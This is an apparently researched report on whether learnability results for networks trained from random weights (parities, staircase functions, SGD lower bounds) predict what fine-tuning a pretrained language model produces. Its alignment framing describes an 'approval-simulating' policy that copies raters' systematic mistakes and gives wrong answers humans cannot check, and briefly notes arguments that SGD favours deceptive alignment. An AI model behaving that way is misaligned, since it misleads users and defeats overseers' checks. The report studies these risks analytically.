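# Whether learnability results for networks trained from scratch transfer to fine-tuning pretrained language models

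## The question and the terms it needs

Learnability results describe which functions a neural network can learn from examples, and how much data or training time learning them takes. Many of the best-known results are for networks that start with random weights. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it with a much smaller amount of further training (fine-tuning), often on ratings from people. Some arguments in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, use results about random starting weights to predict what fine-tuning will produce. Whether this is justified depends on how much the starting weights affect learning.

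Suppose a company wants a model that answers questions about software, and hires raters to approve or reject its answers to 10,000 questions. The raters are competent but rarely run the code. On 9,800 questions they approve the correct answer. On the other 200 they reject it and approve a wrong answer that looks tidier and more confident. Two policies (rules for turning a question into an answer) do well on this data. The intended solution gives the correct answer, which is what the raters meant to reward. The approval-simulating solution predicts which answer the raters will approve, including when they are mistaken, and gives that answer. The policies agree on the 9,800 questions but differ on the other 200 and, more seriously, on every later question that is too hard for a rater to check.

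How much the 200 mistakes matter depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern. If the raters slipped at random, both policies would earn about the same score, because nobody can predict pure inattention. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the approval-simulating solution scores up to two percentage points higher. There is reason to expect a pattern, because people have limited knowledge and cognitive biases, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out, and different ways of asking them a question interact with those biases differently.

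If the company finds and deletes the 200 bad ratings, nothing in the remaining data separates the two policies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the general point in its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, that infinitely many functions can match a training set but differ on other inputs, and that inductive biases determine which of them a model learns. Inductive biases are preferences for some functions over others that come from the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data and similar choices. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call the same condition underspecification in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that two networks can perform equally well in training and still compute their outputs in essentially different ways.

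Even with the 200 ratings kept in, training can produce a policy with a slightly worse score if that policy is much easier to learn. With or without them, the result depends heavily on which policy training reaches more easily from its starting point.

### Training vocabulary

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent adjusts them step by step. At each step it computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss (a measure of error on the training examples), then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)), where w(t) is the list of weights after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

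The question of transfer depends on where the formula's initial weights, w(0), come from. In training from scratch, they are drawn at random. Pretraining a language model is training from scratch on one task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and continues training on a smaller set of examples or on a reward.

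In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces answers, each answer gets a score, or reward, based on human judgements, and fine-tuning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on human raters' comparisons between answers. If the raters make systematic mistakes, the reward model can learn them and pass them on to the language model.

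### Human simulators and direct translators

The contrast between the two policies comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted recordings look good. Some actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may then contain information about the tampering that the footage does not show. The problem is how to train the model to report that information.

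The running example is a diamond monitored by a camera. One network, the predictor, forecasts the footage. A second component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People supply the training answers for situations they can judge. A reporter can get these answers right in two ways. It can be a direct translator, which puts the predictor's internal state into words, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would conclude.

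*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account of proposals from outsiders, describes two worlds in which the two reporters answer differently. In the first, the diamond is safe. In the second, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that the footage is identical. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. A variant shows how abruptly their answers can diverge. A robber puts up a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the undisturbed room, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator reports the diamond missing in the first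 nine and safe in the tenth.

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* extends the contrast to a model that does a job, such as making money, and also answers questions about the world ("why did Alice just wire $1000 into my bank account?"). The developer trains the model on questions that people can reliably answer and hopes it will answer the rest well too. The developer wants the "intended policy", which reports what the model holds to be true. Training might instead produce the "instrumental policy", which does whatever gets a low loss and gives bad answers once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. The post gives two reasons this might happen. First, the instrumental policy can get a lower loss by reproducing predictable errors in the data. Second, a model that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery to get a low loss, but may have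 to build new machinery to translate its own state into plain language.

That second reason concerns what a model can do easily with machinery it already has, so it does not depend on random weights. The ELK set-up doesn't either, since the reporter learns to answer questions on top of a predictor that has already been trained. The step from learnability theorems therefore came from somewhere other than the work that supplied the two characters, though the two sources are easy to confuse.

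The names borrowed from ELK can mislead. According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, readers often mistake the human simulator for a system that wants to look good to people. In ELK, it is a reporter that ignores the predictor and does its own reasoning, roughly as a person would. It fails on hard questions because it can't answer them. An approval-simulating language model could instead have the correct answer available and give the popular one. In this report, "intended" and "approval-simulating" describe how a policy maps questions to answers, not what the model wants.

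### The inference under test

Stated in full, the argument from learnability runs:

1. From random weights, gradient descent finds some functions far sooner than others of similar form.
2. The intended solution and the approval-simulating solution differ in the same way, so that one is much easier to find than the other.
3. Therefore training on human feedback will favour the easier one.

Theorems support Step 1. The standard example is parity, where the output depends on whether a hidden set of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. *The subset parity learning problem* explains the result for people who work on AI safety, but draws no conclusion about human approval. Steps 2 and 3 are additions, and the argument depends mostly on them.

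Alignment research has used arguments of this form before. *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* starts from what a random model that does well on the training objective would probably be like, then asks whether any properties of SGD favour a better one. It concludes that SGD favours deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training as a means to some other goal.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a more exact version. They compare a simple but misaligned solution with a complex but aligned one that fits the data slightly better, and ask which has the higher posterior probability under Bayesian inference after n examples. Let a be the extra loss per example of the simple solution, and b the extra complexity of the complex one, measured by the local learning coefficient. Ignoring smaller terms, the simple solution is more probable as long as n / log n < b / a. With a =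 0.01 and b = 50, it is more probable until about 55,000 examples. So even when the training data single out the right behaviour, Bayesian inference can favour a simpler approximation until there are enough examples.

In the case of the software raters, the formula does not determine which policy is simpler. If approval-simulation were the more complex policy, the same inequality would favour the intended solution for a time, despite the 200 predictable errors. The calculation also needs a prior, a distribution over weights before any data arrive. The paper suggests using an independent bell curve for each weight, by analogy with the usual random initialisation, but a base model's weights are nothing like a draw from that distribution. It is also uncertain whether SGD behaves like Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one encouraging case, in which small transformers (the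 architecture behind current language models) learning a regression task approached a simple, general solution first and a more complex, memorising one later. This gives the analogy some support, but the task is very different from one involving human approval.

### Where pretraining enters

Pretraining does not affect step 1, since a theorem about random weights stays true whatever developers do with other weights. But it could break step 2. For a fine-tuned model, the relevant comparison is how much extra information, data or weight change each policy needs, given the pretrained model. Human text contains many correct statements about software, as well as reviews, corrections and complaints that record how people react to such statements. A network that predicts all of this may already hold much of what either policy requires.

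Pretraining could reverse which solution takes less training to learn. Suppose that, from random weights, the approval-simulating solution takes 1,000 units of training and the intended solution takes 10,000. If pretraining has already covered 500 of the 1,000 and 9,900 of the 10,000, the approval-simulating solution needs 500 more units and the intended solution only 100. Other figures would preserve the original order or widen the gap. The from-scratch amounts alone are not enough to determine which of these cases holds.

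*The subset parity learning problem* notes that an advanced language model might well solve a parity puzzle stated in words by drawing on the mathematical texts it was trained on, even though gradient updates on examples of that one parity function would make no progress. The paper concludes that its theorem implies no limit on the mathematical ability of language models.

Step 3 could fail even where step 2 holds. The model may already follow one of the two policies when fine-tuning begins. Training then only has to preserve that policy, which can take little training even if learning it from scratch would have taken a lot. The Alignment Research Center describes a similar hope as common among machine-learning researchers, that a system made honest early will stay honest because preserving honesty takes smaller updates than switching to dishonesty. The centre objects that a growing model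 may acquire a new way of predicting the world. Honest reporting would then need a new translation, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be the smaller change. On this account, the reporter would probably translate honestly in some places and simulate people in others. The objection depends on translation being much more complex than simulation, so it describes a possible failure rather than a forecast. Both the hope and the objection depend on the distance from the current weights, which the original three-step argument leaves out.

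RLHF adds a complication because the reward can only act on answers that the model produces. If the base model almost never gives the answers a high-scoring policy would give, that policy receives hardly any reinforcement, even if it is simple by some other measure.

### Bounds, rankings and mechanisms

AISI lists the gap between typical training set-ups and their theoretical models among its open problems, and asks for either reasonable assurance that the gap is inconsequential or a good theoretical understanding of it. What would count as closing the gap depends on what is supposed to transfer, and there are at least three candidates.

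The most demanding result to transfer is a numerical bound, for example that learning a certain function of n bits takes at least a given number of steps. The proof of such a bound relies on assumptions about the network, the data and often the distribution of the starting weights. If fine-tuning violates one of these assumptions, the proof no longer applies. The function may still be slow to learn, but someone has to show that separately.

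A ranking transfers if training finds the same solution first from a base model as from random weights, even if it finds both solutions a thousand times sooner from the base model. The three-step inference needs only the ranking, not exact numbers. Testing a ranking requires starting from the same base model and measuring how readily training produces each policy. An experiment that tracks only the intended solution, or only sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), does not show which one training produces more readily.

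The mechanism is the reason one function is quick to learn and another slow. *The subset parity learning problem* argues that gradient descent can learn a function only by assembling it from simpler pieces, each of which it can find and each of which lowers the loss. Parity has no such pieces, because a guess at the hidden set of bits does no better than chance even when it is almost right. Nothing in this explanation involves language or random weights, and it could well hold during fine-tuning, where a behaviour whose intermediate stages earn no reward should be slow to appear. But pretraining may already have supplied more of the pieces for the policy that is slower to learn from scratch, and the same mechanism would then make that policy the faster one to learn in fine-tuning. Using the mechanism to predict the outcome of RLHF therefore also requires finding out which pieces the base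 model has.

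## Learning parities and staircase functions from random weights

In sparse parity, the input is a list of n bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the others. The label y is the product of k of these bits, and the learner does not know which k. With k = 3 the label might be x4·x17·x31, which is −1 whenever an odd number of those three bits are −1. (From here on, n counts input bits, not examples.)

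In principle, very little data is enough to identify the hidden bits, and the difficulty lies in computing them from that data. With 40 input bits, there are 9,880 possible sets of three and 3,838,380 possible sets of six. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so a learner needs at least 14 examples to identify a set of three and 22 to identify a set of six. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states that on the order of k log n examples are enough to identify k hidden bits among n input bits.

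### Why the first gradient is so weak

Suppose a learner has correctly guessed that x4 and x17 matter but has not found x31. Since x31 is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the label is still +1 half the time, whatever x4 and x17 are. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) states the general result that a k-bit parity is uncorrelated with every function of k − 1 or fewer bits. A nearly correct guess such as x4·x17·x30 is also uncorrelated with the label, agreeing with it on exactly half of all inputs.

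A short calculation shows what this does to gradient descent. A single neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed curve σ, the activation function, so its output is f(x) = σ(w1x1 + … + wnxn). Take the loss −y·f(x), which is low when the output agrees with the label. Averaged over all inputs, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight wi is

−E[ y · xi · σ′(w1x1 + … + wnxn) ],

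where E means the average and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. If xi is one of the k hidden bits, it cancels against itself in y (because xi² = 1), and y·xi is the product of the other k − 1 hidden bits. If xi is irrelevant, y·xi is a product of k + 1 bits. Either way, the gradient is the average of σ′ times a product of bits. Mathematicians call such an average a Fourier coefficient, and its order is the number of bits in the product. The network can tell a relevant bit from an irrelevant one only through the difference between coefficients of order k − 1 and order k + 1.

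Both are tiny. Expanding σ′ in powers of the weighted sum gives a term that multiplies k − 1 particular bits by their weights. Random starting weights are typically about n^(−1/2) in size, so the coefficient is about n^(−(k−1)/2) for a relevant bit and n^(−(k+1)/2) for an irrelevant one. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) gives the same two orders of magnitude. Detecting an average of size γ amid the randomness of ±1 labels takes about 1/γ² examples, which is n^(k−1) here.

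Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, when n = 40 and k = 3, the gradient on a relevant weight is about 1/40, or 0.025, and finding the hidden bits takes about 1,600 examples. When k = 6, the gradient is about 0.0001 and finding the hidden bits takes about 102 million examples, 64,000 times as many.

The omitted constants can matter. Barak and colleagues work out one case exactly, a neuron with all weights equal to one and the common ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones. Its derivative σ′ is 1 when most input bits are +1 and 0 when most are −1, so σ′ is a majority vote, whose Fourier coefficients have a known formula. For n = 41 and k = 6, the formula gives a gradient of 0.00013 on relevant weights and 0.00002 on irrelevant ones. The rough estimate was therefore close for the relevant bits but overstated the contrast with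 the others. For k = 3, the same neuron gets no signal, because reversing every bit reverses the majority vote, and this symmetry makes the second-order coefficients exactly zero. Adding a large enough constant to the weighted sum breaks the symmetry, as do many other activation functions. The figure of 0.025 applies to neurons without this symmetry.

### Progress that the loss curve hides

Barak and colleagues then tested whether ordinary networks learn sparse parities in practice. They trained fifteen kinds of network, including two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons and single neurons with sine-shaped activation functions. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 determined the parity, and they tried every combination of these sizes. They used batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples, three loss functions and three ways of drawing the random starting weights. In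 every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps for at least one of four learning rates. A small transformer also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. This is close to the best that theory allows for the wide class of algorithms that learn only from noisy averages over the data. The agreement holds for small problems, but the exponent got worse as n increased, so the experiments do not show that networks stay near the limit at larger sizes.

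In most of these runs the error stayed at chance for a long time and then fell abruptly. Three results suggest that SGD was not simply searching at random for the right bits. If each step had the same independent chance of success, the first step would be the most likely to succeed, but none of a million runs finished unusually early. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples also took similar times, which would not happen in a random search. Finally, wider networks did not speed up learning in the way that extra random guesses would.

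Instead, the small difference between relevant and irrelevant weights builds up from the start. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since initialisation and found that it rose while the loss was flat, in a way that distinguished these runs from training on random labels. They also proved, for a simplified network with k of at least 3, that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of training when n is large. Someone who measured only accuracy would therefore miss this progress until shortly before the network learned the task. This matters for any argument that a behaviour is out of reach because training has not yet produced a trace of it.

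### Hard for gradient descent, easy for algebra

If the labels contain no errors, the hidden set can be found by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. When the bits are written as 0 and 1 instead of +1 and −1, the label is the sum of the hidden bits modulo 2. Each example is therefore a linear equation in n unknowns, one for whether each bit belongs to the hidden set. *The subset parity learning problem* gives a requirement of about 2n examples and a running time of about n³. For n = 40, that is about 80 examples and 64,000 elementary operations, regardless of the hidden set's size.

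So the need for 102 million examples comes from the learning method. Gradient descent uses averages over examples, and these contain almost no information about the hidden set. Elimination combines individual equations, so it fails when some of them are false. Barak and colleagues note that when even a small share of labels is wrong, researchers believe every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. Their networks still learned with a constant rate of wrong labels. The large gap between gradient descent and the best alternative therefore applies to clean data, whereas human ratings contain errors.

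The computation needed to learn a parity also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 95% instead of 50%. Each relevant bit then correlates with the label on its own. For k = 6 the covariance is 0.9⁵ × (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.11, compared with zero for an irrelevant bit. Cornacchia and Mossel used this correlation to design a curriculum in which a network trains first on biased inputs and then on uniform ones. They proved that for even k the total computation is a power of n whose exponent does not grow with k. In their experiments, networks with 100 hidden neurons learned parities of 20 bits out of 100 with this curriculum.

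Both stages are necessary. A network trained only on lopsided inputs reached zero training loss but still made errors on evenly distributed ones, because its training data contained almost no inputs with about equal numbers of +1s and −1s. Its weights did pick out the relevant bits, so the second stage could start from them. Without a curriculum, the lower bound that Cornacchia and Mossel cite for gradient methods of limited precision holds for any architecture and any starting weights, as long as both are chosen without knowledge of the hidden set.

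### How a staircase function gets learned

A curriculum puts the easier material into the inputs. The target function can contain easier material too. Compare

- x1x2x3, a three-bit parity, and
- x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, a staircase function.

Both functions depend on the same three of the n bits, and both contain the product of those three bits. A method that fits a weighted sum of fixed features needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either one, but for a neural network the two differ greatly in difficulty.

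The weights of one neuron, starting near zero, show why. The slope for w1 involves the average of y·x1. For the staircase, y·x1 = 1 + x2 + x2x3, whose average is 1. This strong signal does not shrink as n grows, so w1 starts to move at once. The weight w2 gets no signal yet, since y·x2 = x1x2 + x1 + x1x3 averages to zero.

Once w1 has grown, though, the neuron's σ′ varies with x1, so the x1 that the target's second term contributes to y·x2 no longer averages out and gives w2 a push proportional to w1. When w1 and w2 are both sizeable, σ′ contains a component proportional to w1·w2·x1x2. The target's third term contributes x1x2 to y·x3, so w3 gets a push proportional to w1·w2.

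The target x1x2x3 alone has no such start. The push on w1 is proportional to w2·w3, the push on w2 to w1·w3, and the push on w3 to w1·w2. With random weights of about n^(−1/2), each product is about 1/n, which is the 0.025 from the earlier example. Because each weight's growth rate is limited by the size of the other two, all three have to grow together.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, turned this into a criterion. A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit not in any earlier term. The terms need not form a single chain. For example, x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 has the property because the first four terms introduce every bit the last one contains. The function x1 + x1x2x3 lacks it because the second term adds both x2 and x3.

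The theorem is about which functions two-layer networks can learn from a number of examples proportional to n, when they train on fresh examples under a particular scaling of width and step size. A function must have the merged-staircase property to be learned this way. Without it, in the limit of large n, some weights that start at zero stay there. In x1 + x1x2x3, for instance, w2 stays at zero as long as w3 is zero, and vice versa.

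The property is also nearly sufficient. The exceptions are functions with certain symmetries, such as x1 + x2 + x1x3 + x2x4. Swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 leaves this function unchanged, so training gives equal weights to bits 1 and 2 and equal weights to bits 3 and 4, and the network never learns that bit 1 pairs with bit 3 and bit 2 with bit 4. Almost any change to the coefficients removes the problem. In a simulation by Abbe and colleagues with 100 input bits and a four-term staircase, the network learned the terms one after another, from shortest to longest.

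### The cost of a leap

Most functions are neither perfect staircases nor bare parities. The 2023 paper by the same authors measures where a function falls between the two with a number called the leap. For each ordering of the function's terms, there is a largest number of new bits that any one term introduces. The leap is the smallest value of that maximum over all orderings. It is 1 for x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, 2 for x1 + x1x2x3, and 3 for x1x2x3 alone.

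Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD, which uses a fresh example at each step, needs about n^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Each step takes about n operations, so the total time is about n^max(leap, 2). If a function has several leaps, the largest determines the approximate time. The table applies the conjecture to three targets that all contain the same six-bit product, omitting constants and logarithms.

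| Target function | Leap | Steps of online SGD | For n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 6 | n⁵ | 102,400,000 |
| x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 3 | n² | 1,600 |
| x1 + x1x2 + … + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 1 | n | 40 |

Abbe and colleagues prove a narrower result. Their theorems cover two-layer networks, inputs drawn from a normal distribution instead of ±1 bits, and sums in which each term contains the one before. The theorems also assume that the layers are trained one at a time, with a cap on how far the weights can grow. For ±1 bits and ordinary SGD, they offer simulations. In one simulation, the target had terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits out of 100, so its successive leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in stages separated by plateaus of about n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps, as the conjecture predicts.

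The table shows that how hard a behaviour is to learn can depend on what else the target rewards. The six-bit product takes 102 million steps with one target and 40 steps with another. This matters for the software raters in the earlier example, whose approvals match correctness on 98% of questions. A network trained to predict approval could get most of the way by learning correctness, then pick up the raters' biases in a later, smaller step. Or it could start with tidiness and confidence, which are easy to detect, and add correctness afterwards. The leap would settle which order to expect, but nobody can compute it here, because its definition needs a list of independent input variables and a way to write each policy as a sum of products of them, and a question about software comes with neither.

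### Gaussian inputs and the information exponent

A parallel line of work replaces bits with continuous inputs. Each of n coordinates comes from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and the label depends on the input only through one hidden direction: y = g(z), where z is the input's coordinate along that direction. The learner has to find the direction. Here the Hermite polynomials take over the role of products of bits. The first four are

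- He1(z) = z
- He2(z) = z² − 1
- He3(z) = z³ − 3z
- He4(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

and any two of them are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. Any reasonable g is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, plus a constant. The information exponent of g is the lowest degree, from 1 upwards, that appears in the sum with a non-zero weight. The plain cube z³ equals He3 + 3·He1, so its exponent is 1. Subtract the linear part and the exponent jumps to 3.

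The exponent sets the strength of the first signal for much the same reason as k did for parity. A random weight vector overlaps with the hidden direction by about n^(−1/2), and the gradient towards that direction is proportional to the overlap raised to the power of the exponent minus one. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved in 2021 how many steps online SGD then takes to do clearly better than a random guess at the direction. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, give their result as follows, for information exponent ℓ:

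- about n steps if ℓ = 1
- about n log n steps if ℓ = 2
- about n^(ℓ−1) steps if ℓ is greater than 2.

Online SGD uses each example once, so these are also the numbers of examples it needs. With 5,000 input coordinates, they are about 5,000 for ℓ = 1, 43,000 for ℓ = 2 and 25 million for ℓ = 3, again ignoring constants. Once the network clearly overlaps with the right direction, it learns the rest quickly.

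The leap extends the information exponent to targets with several hidden directions. On Gaussian inputs, He3 has a leap of 3, the same as its information exponent. Unlike the exponent, which describes only how training escapes from its random start, the leap also accounts for later plateaus.

### What changes when training reuses its data

All of these step counts assume that the learner sees each example only once. Developers often pass over the same data several times, and Dandi and colleagues showed that this changes which functions are easy to learn. They trained a two-layer network by gradient descent, reusing a single batch at every step, with a batch size that was a fixed multiple of n. On He3, with 5,000 coordinates and 15,000 examples, the network had a clear overlap with the hidden direction after two steps. A network trained on a fresh batch at every step had learned nothing by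 then.

The first step adds a small multiple of each training input, scaled by that input's label, to the neuron's weights, even though it appears to achieve nothing in either case. When the same example is used again, its own label contributes to the neuron's weighted sum. This contribution matters because an input's product with itself is about n, far larger than its product with any other input. The slope σ′ now depends on the label, so the second gradient averages F(y)·z instead of y·z, where F is some curved function of the label.

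That is enough for He3, where y = z³ − 3z. The first step finds no direction because the average of y·z is 3 − 3 = 0, but the average of y³·z is 324. Nobody has to choose the function F or apply it by hand, because the second pass over the data does both automatically.

The result refuted a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues in the 2023 paper on leaps that reusing data could lower the number of examples to about n^(leap/2) at best, or n^1.5 for He3. Dandi and colleagues needed only a number of examples proportional to n, and they proved the same for a broad class of functions with larger leaps.

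This mechanism does not help with some functions. He4 takes the same value at z and −z, so F(y)·z averages to zero for every F. Dandi and colleagues proved that no fixed number of steps is enough for such symmetric targets with batches of this size. For the Gaussian version of three-bit parity, the product z1z2z3, F(y)·z1 also averages to zero, because reversing the signs of z1 and z2 leaves the product unchanged but reverses z1.

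Parity on ±1 bits presents an even simpler obstacle. The label takes only two values, so any F(y) is a constant plus a multiple of y, and transforming the label adds no information. Reusing examples can still reduce the number needed, but in a different way. Barak and colleagues found that networks trained repeatedly on far fewer than n^k examples first memorised them and then, much later, began to label new inputs correctly. This saves data but requires long training, whereas He3 can be learned in two steps.

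The order in which functions become learnable can therefore depend on the training procedure, even when the starting weights are always random. With fresh examples at every step, He2 takes far fewer steps to learn than He3, 43,000 against 25 million in the example above. With a reused batch, the network learns the direction of He3 in two steps, while He2, which is symmetric, takes a number of steps that grows with n, though the theorem does not establish how fast. So even without pretraining, a ranking of two solutions based on a theorem about online SGD may not hold for a developer who goes through a set of ratings three times. It may not hold for a single pass either. Dandi and colleagues expect real data, which contains many near-duplicates, to behave more like a reused batch than like the independent examples of the theorems. Their argument for this is informal, and their proofs are for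 Gaussian inputs.

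## Which hardness results survive a change of starting weights

Some lower bounds hold for any starting weights, including pretrained ones, provided the weights carry no information about the function to be learned. Others assume that the weights are random or symmetric, so they don't apply to a base model, whose weights are neither.

### A bound for every starting point

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) gives a short proof of the first kind. The proof uses N possible target functions h1, …, hN with values ±1, any two of them uncorrelated. Parities meet this condition because the product of two different parities is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of their two sets of bits, and this averages to zero over random inputs. Each parity's square averages to one, so parities are orthonormal, like perpendicular vectors of length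 one.

A vector's squared components along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its squared length. Bessel's inequality is the same statement for functions. For any fixed function g of the input,

E[g·h1]² + E[g·h2]² + … + E[g·hN]² ≤ E[g²].

Dividing by N, the squared correlation of g with a target picked at random from the N is on average at most E[g²]/N.

To apply this to gradient descent, let p(x) be the network's output and use the squared loss ½(p − h)². The slope of the loss with respect to weight wj is E[(p − h)·gj], where gj(x) is the rate at which the output changes with wj. Only the term −E[h·gj] depends on the target h. For fixed weights, gj depends only on the input, so Bessel's inequality applies to it. The squared size of the target-dependent part of the gradient, summed over all the weights, is therefore at most G²/N on average, where G² is the sum of E[gj²]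 over the weights.

This argument does not depend on the architecture or on where the weights came from. With 40 input bits there are 9,880 candidate triples, and the part of the gradient that distinguishes one triple from another has a typical size of at most G/99. For the 3,838,380 sets of six bits, the limit is G/1,959. If the parity can involve any subset of 30 input bits, there are about a billion candidates and the limit is G/32,768. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with ten hidden neurons per input bit on parities of random subsets. At around 30 bits, accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train.

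### Noise, batch size and a start that can learn anything

A small signal does not by itself prevent learning, because with exact gradients and unlimited precision, a suitably built network could amplify even a minute difference between two targets. The proofs therefore assume that each gradient has an error large enough to hide the signal. For parities of arbitrary subsets, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an error far below a computer's rounding error is enough to make the number of steps exponential in n.

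Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, put the ingredients into one formula. If training adds random noise of size σ at each step and uses fresh batches of m examples, then

accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4).

C is the cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn independently from the family, and it equals 1/N for parities. J is the total size of the steps that training would take if the labels were random. The starting weights affect only J, which stays moderate for any starting weights if the network, the number of steps, the learning rate and the largest allowed gradient are all moderate.

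The batch size matters because a gradient computed from a single example preserves the exact equation that example gives about the hidden set, while an average mixes many such equations. Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD with one example per step can learn any family of functions that some algorithm can learn in polynomial time, meaning that the number of examples and the running time grow no faster than a fixed power of n. For each such family, there is a network of polynomial size whose starting weights make SGD imitate the algorithm and reach almost the same accuracy. The weights do not depend on which function in the family is the target, and the result holds even with a small amount of noise at every step. Parities are one such family because Gaussian elimination can learn them in polynomial time.

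So no theorem can show that SGD fails on an efficiently learnable family from every possible start, unless the theorem restricts batch size, precision or something similar. But Abbe and Sandon construct the special weights to make the network act as a kind of computer run by gradient updates. Their theorem gives no reason to think that pretraining on text produces similar weights.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls between the two results. If J is 100 times σ, the formula guarantees an accuracy below 51% only for batches of at least 10^16 examples, even if C is zero. It gives no guarantee at the batch sizes developers use.

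*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gives a version that is easier to apply to a particular model. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of steps, τ the possible error in each component of the gradient, and δ a probability of success. If rT/(τ²δ) is at most half the number of k-bit parities, then for at least one of those parities the first T steps are, with probability at least 1 − δ, independent of the target. The result assumes worst-case errors and a network scaled so that no weight changes the output at a rate above 1. The starting weights can come from any distribution.

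For a model with a billion weights, the condition fails at the first step when six of 40 bits are relevant, because half the number of candidates is only 1.9 million, so the bound rules nothing out. With ten relevant bits out of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 candidates. Training for 100,000 steps would then fail at least half the time on some parity if gradient errors could reach 0.00004, and estimating a gradient that precisely takes around 660 million examples. For large models, bounds of this kind therefore apply only to very large families of unrelated functions.

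### What pretraining has to supply

The first bound averages over all targets that remain possible given the starting weights. Pretraining can raise the limit only if it provides information about the target, either by ruling out some targets or by making some more likely than others.

Suppose pretraining gives a network weights that single out 8 of the 40 bits, and all the relevant bits are among those 8. The table shows how this changes the number of candidates and the limit on the target-dependent part of the gradient.

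| Target | Candidates among 40 bits | Candidates among 8 bits | Limit before | Limit after | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit parity | 9,880 | 56 | G/99 | G/7.5 | 7.5 of 13.3 bits |
| Six-bit parity | 3,838,380 | 28 | G/1,959 | G/5.3 | 17.1 of 21.9 bits |

The same hint rules out far more candidates for the six-bit parity, leaving it with fewer than the three-bit one. This reverses the order of the two limits on the signal, although pretraining was not designed to favour either target. A particular network may get much less signal than the limit allows, but a from-scratch ranking based on the number of candidates would be wrong for this network.

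The bound is also uninformative for a single function that is known in advance, because with N = 1 the limit is G itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that parity is hard because the hidden set is chosen at random, and that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

This makes the bound hard to apply to the software raters from the first section. To use it against the approval-simulating solution, one would need a large family of ways raters might judge answers, nearly uncorrelated with one another and about equally likely after pretraining. Real judgements don't form such a family. Suppose one policy labels candidate answers +1 or −1 by whether they are correct, and another by whether raters will approve them. If the labels agree in 98% of cases and each policy uses both labels about equally often, their correlation is 0.96, whereas two different parities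 have a correlation of zero. The remaining 2% could still be difficult to predict, but in the example the raters' mistakes follow tidiness and confidence, each of which is visible on its own.

### Bounds that need random or symmetric weights

The second kind of bound concerns one particular function and relies on symmetry to treat it as one of a family. Suppose a network has 40 inputs and all its weights start as independent draws from the same distribution. The starting weights then favor no input over another, so training is as likely to learn x1x2x3 as x7x20x31. A bound on the average over all 9,880 triples therefore applies to each one. A base model's weights distinguish between inputs, so its failure on one target doesn't show whether it would fail on the same target with the inputs renamed.

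Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, used this idea to connect learning with a quantity that researchers can measure before training. The initial alignment (INAL) of a network and a target function f is

INAL = max over neurons v of E[ ⟨f, v⟩² ],

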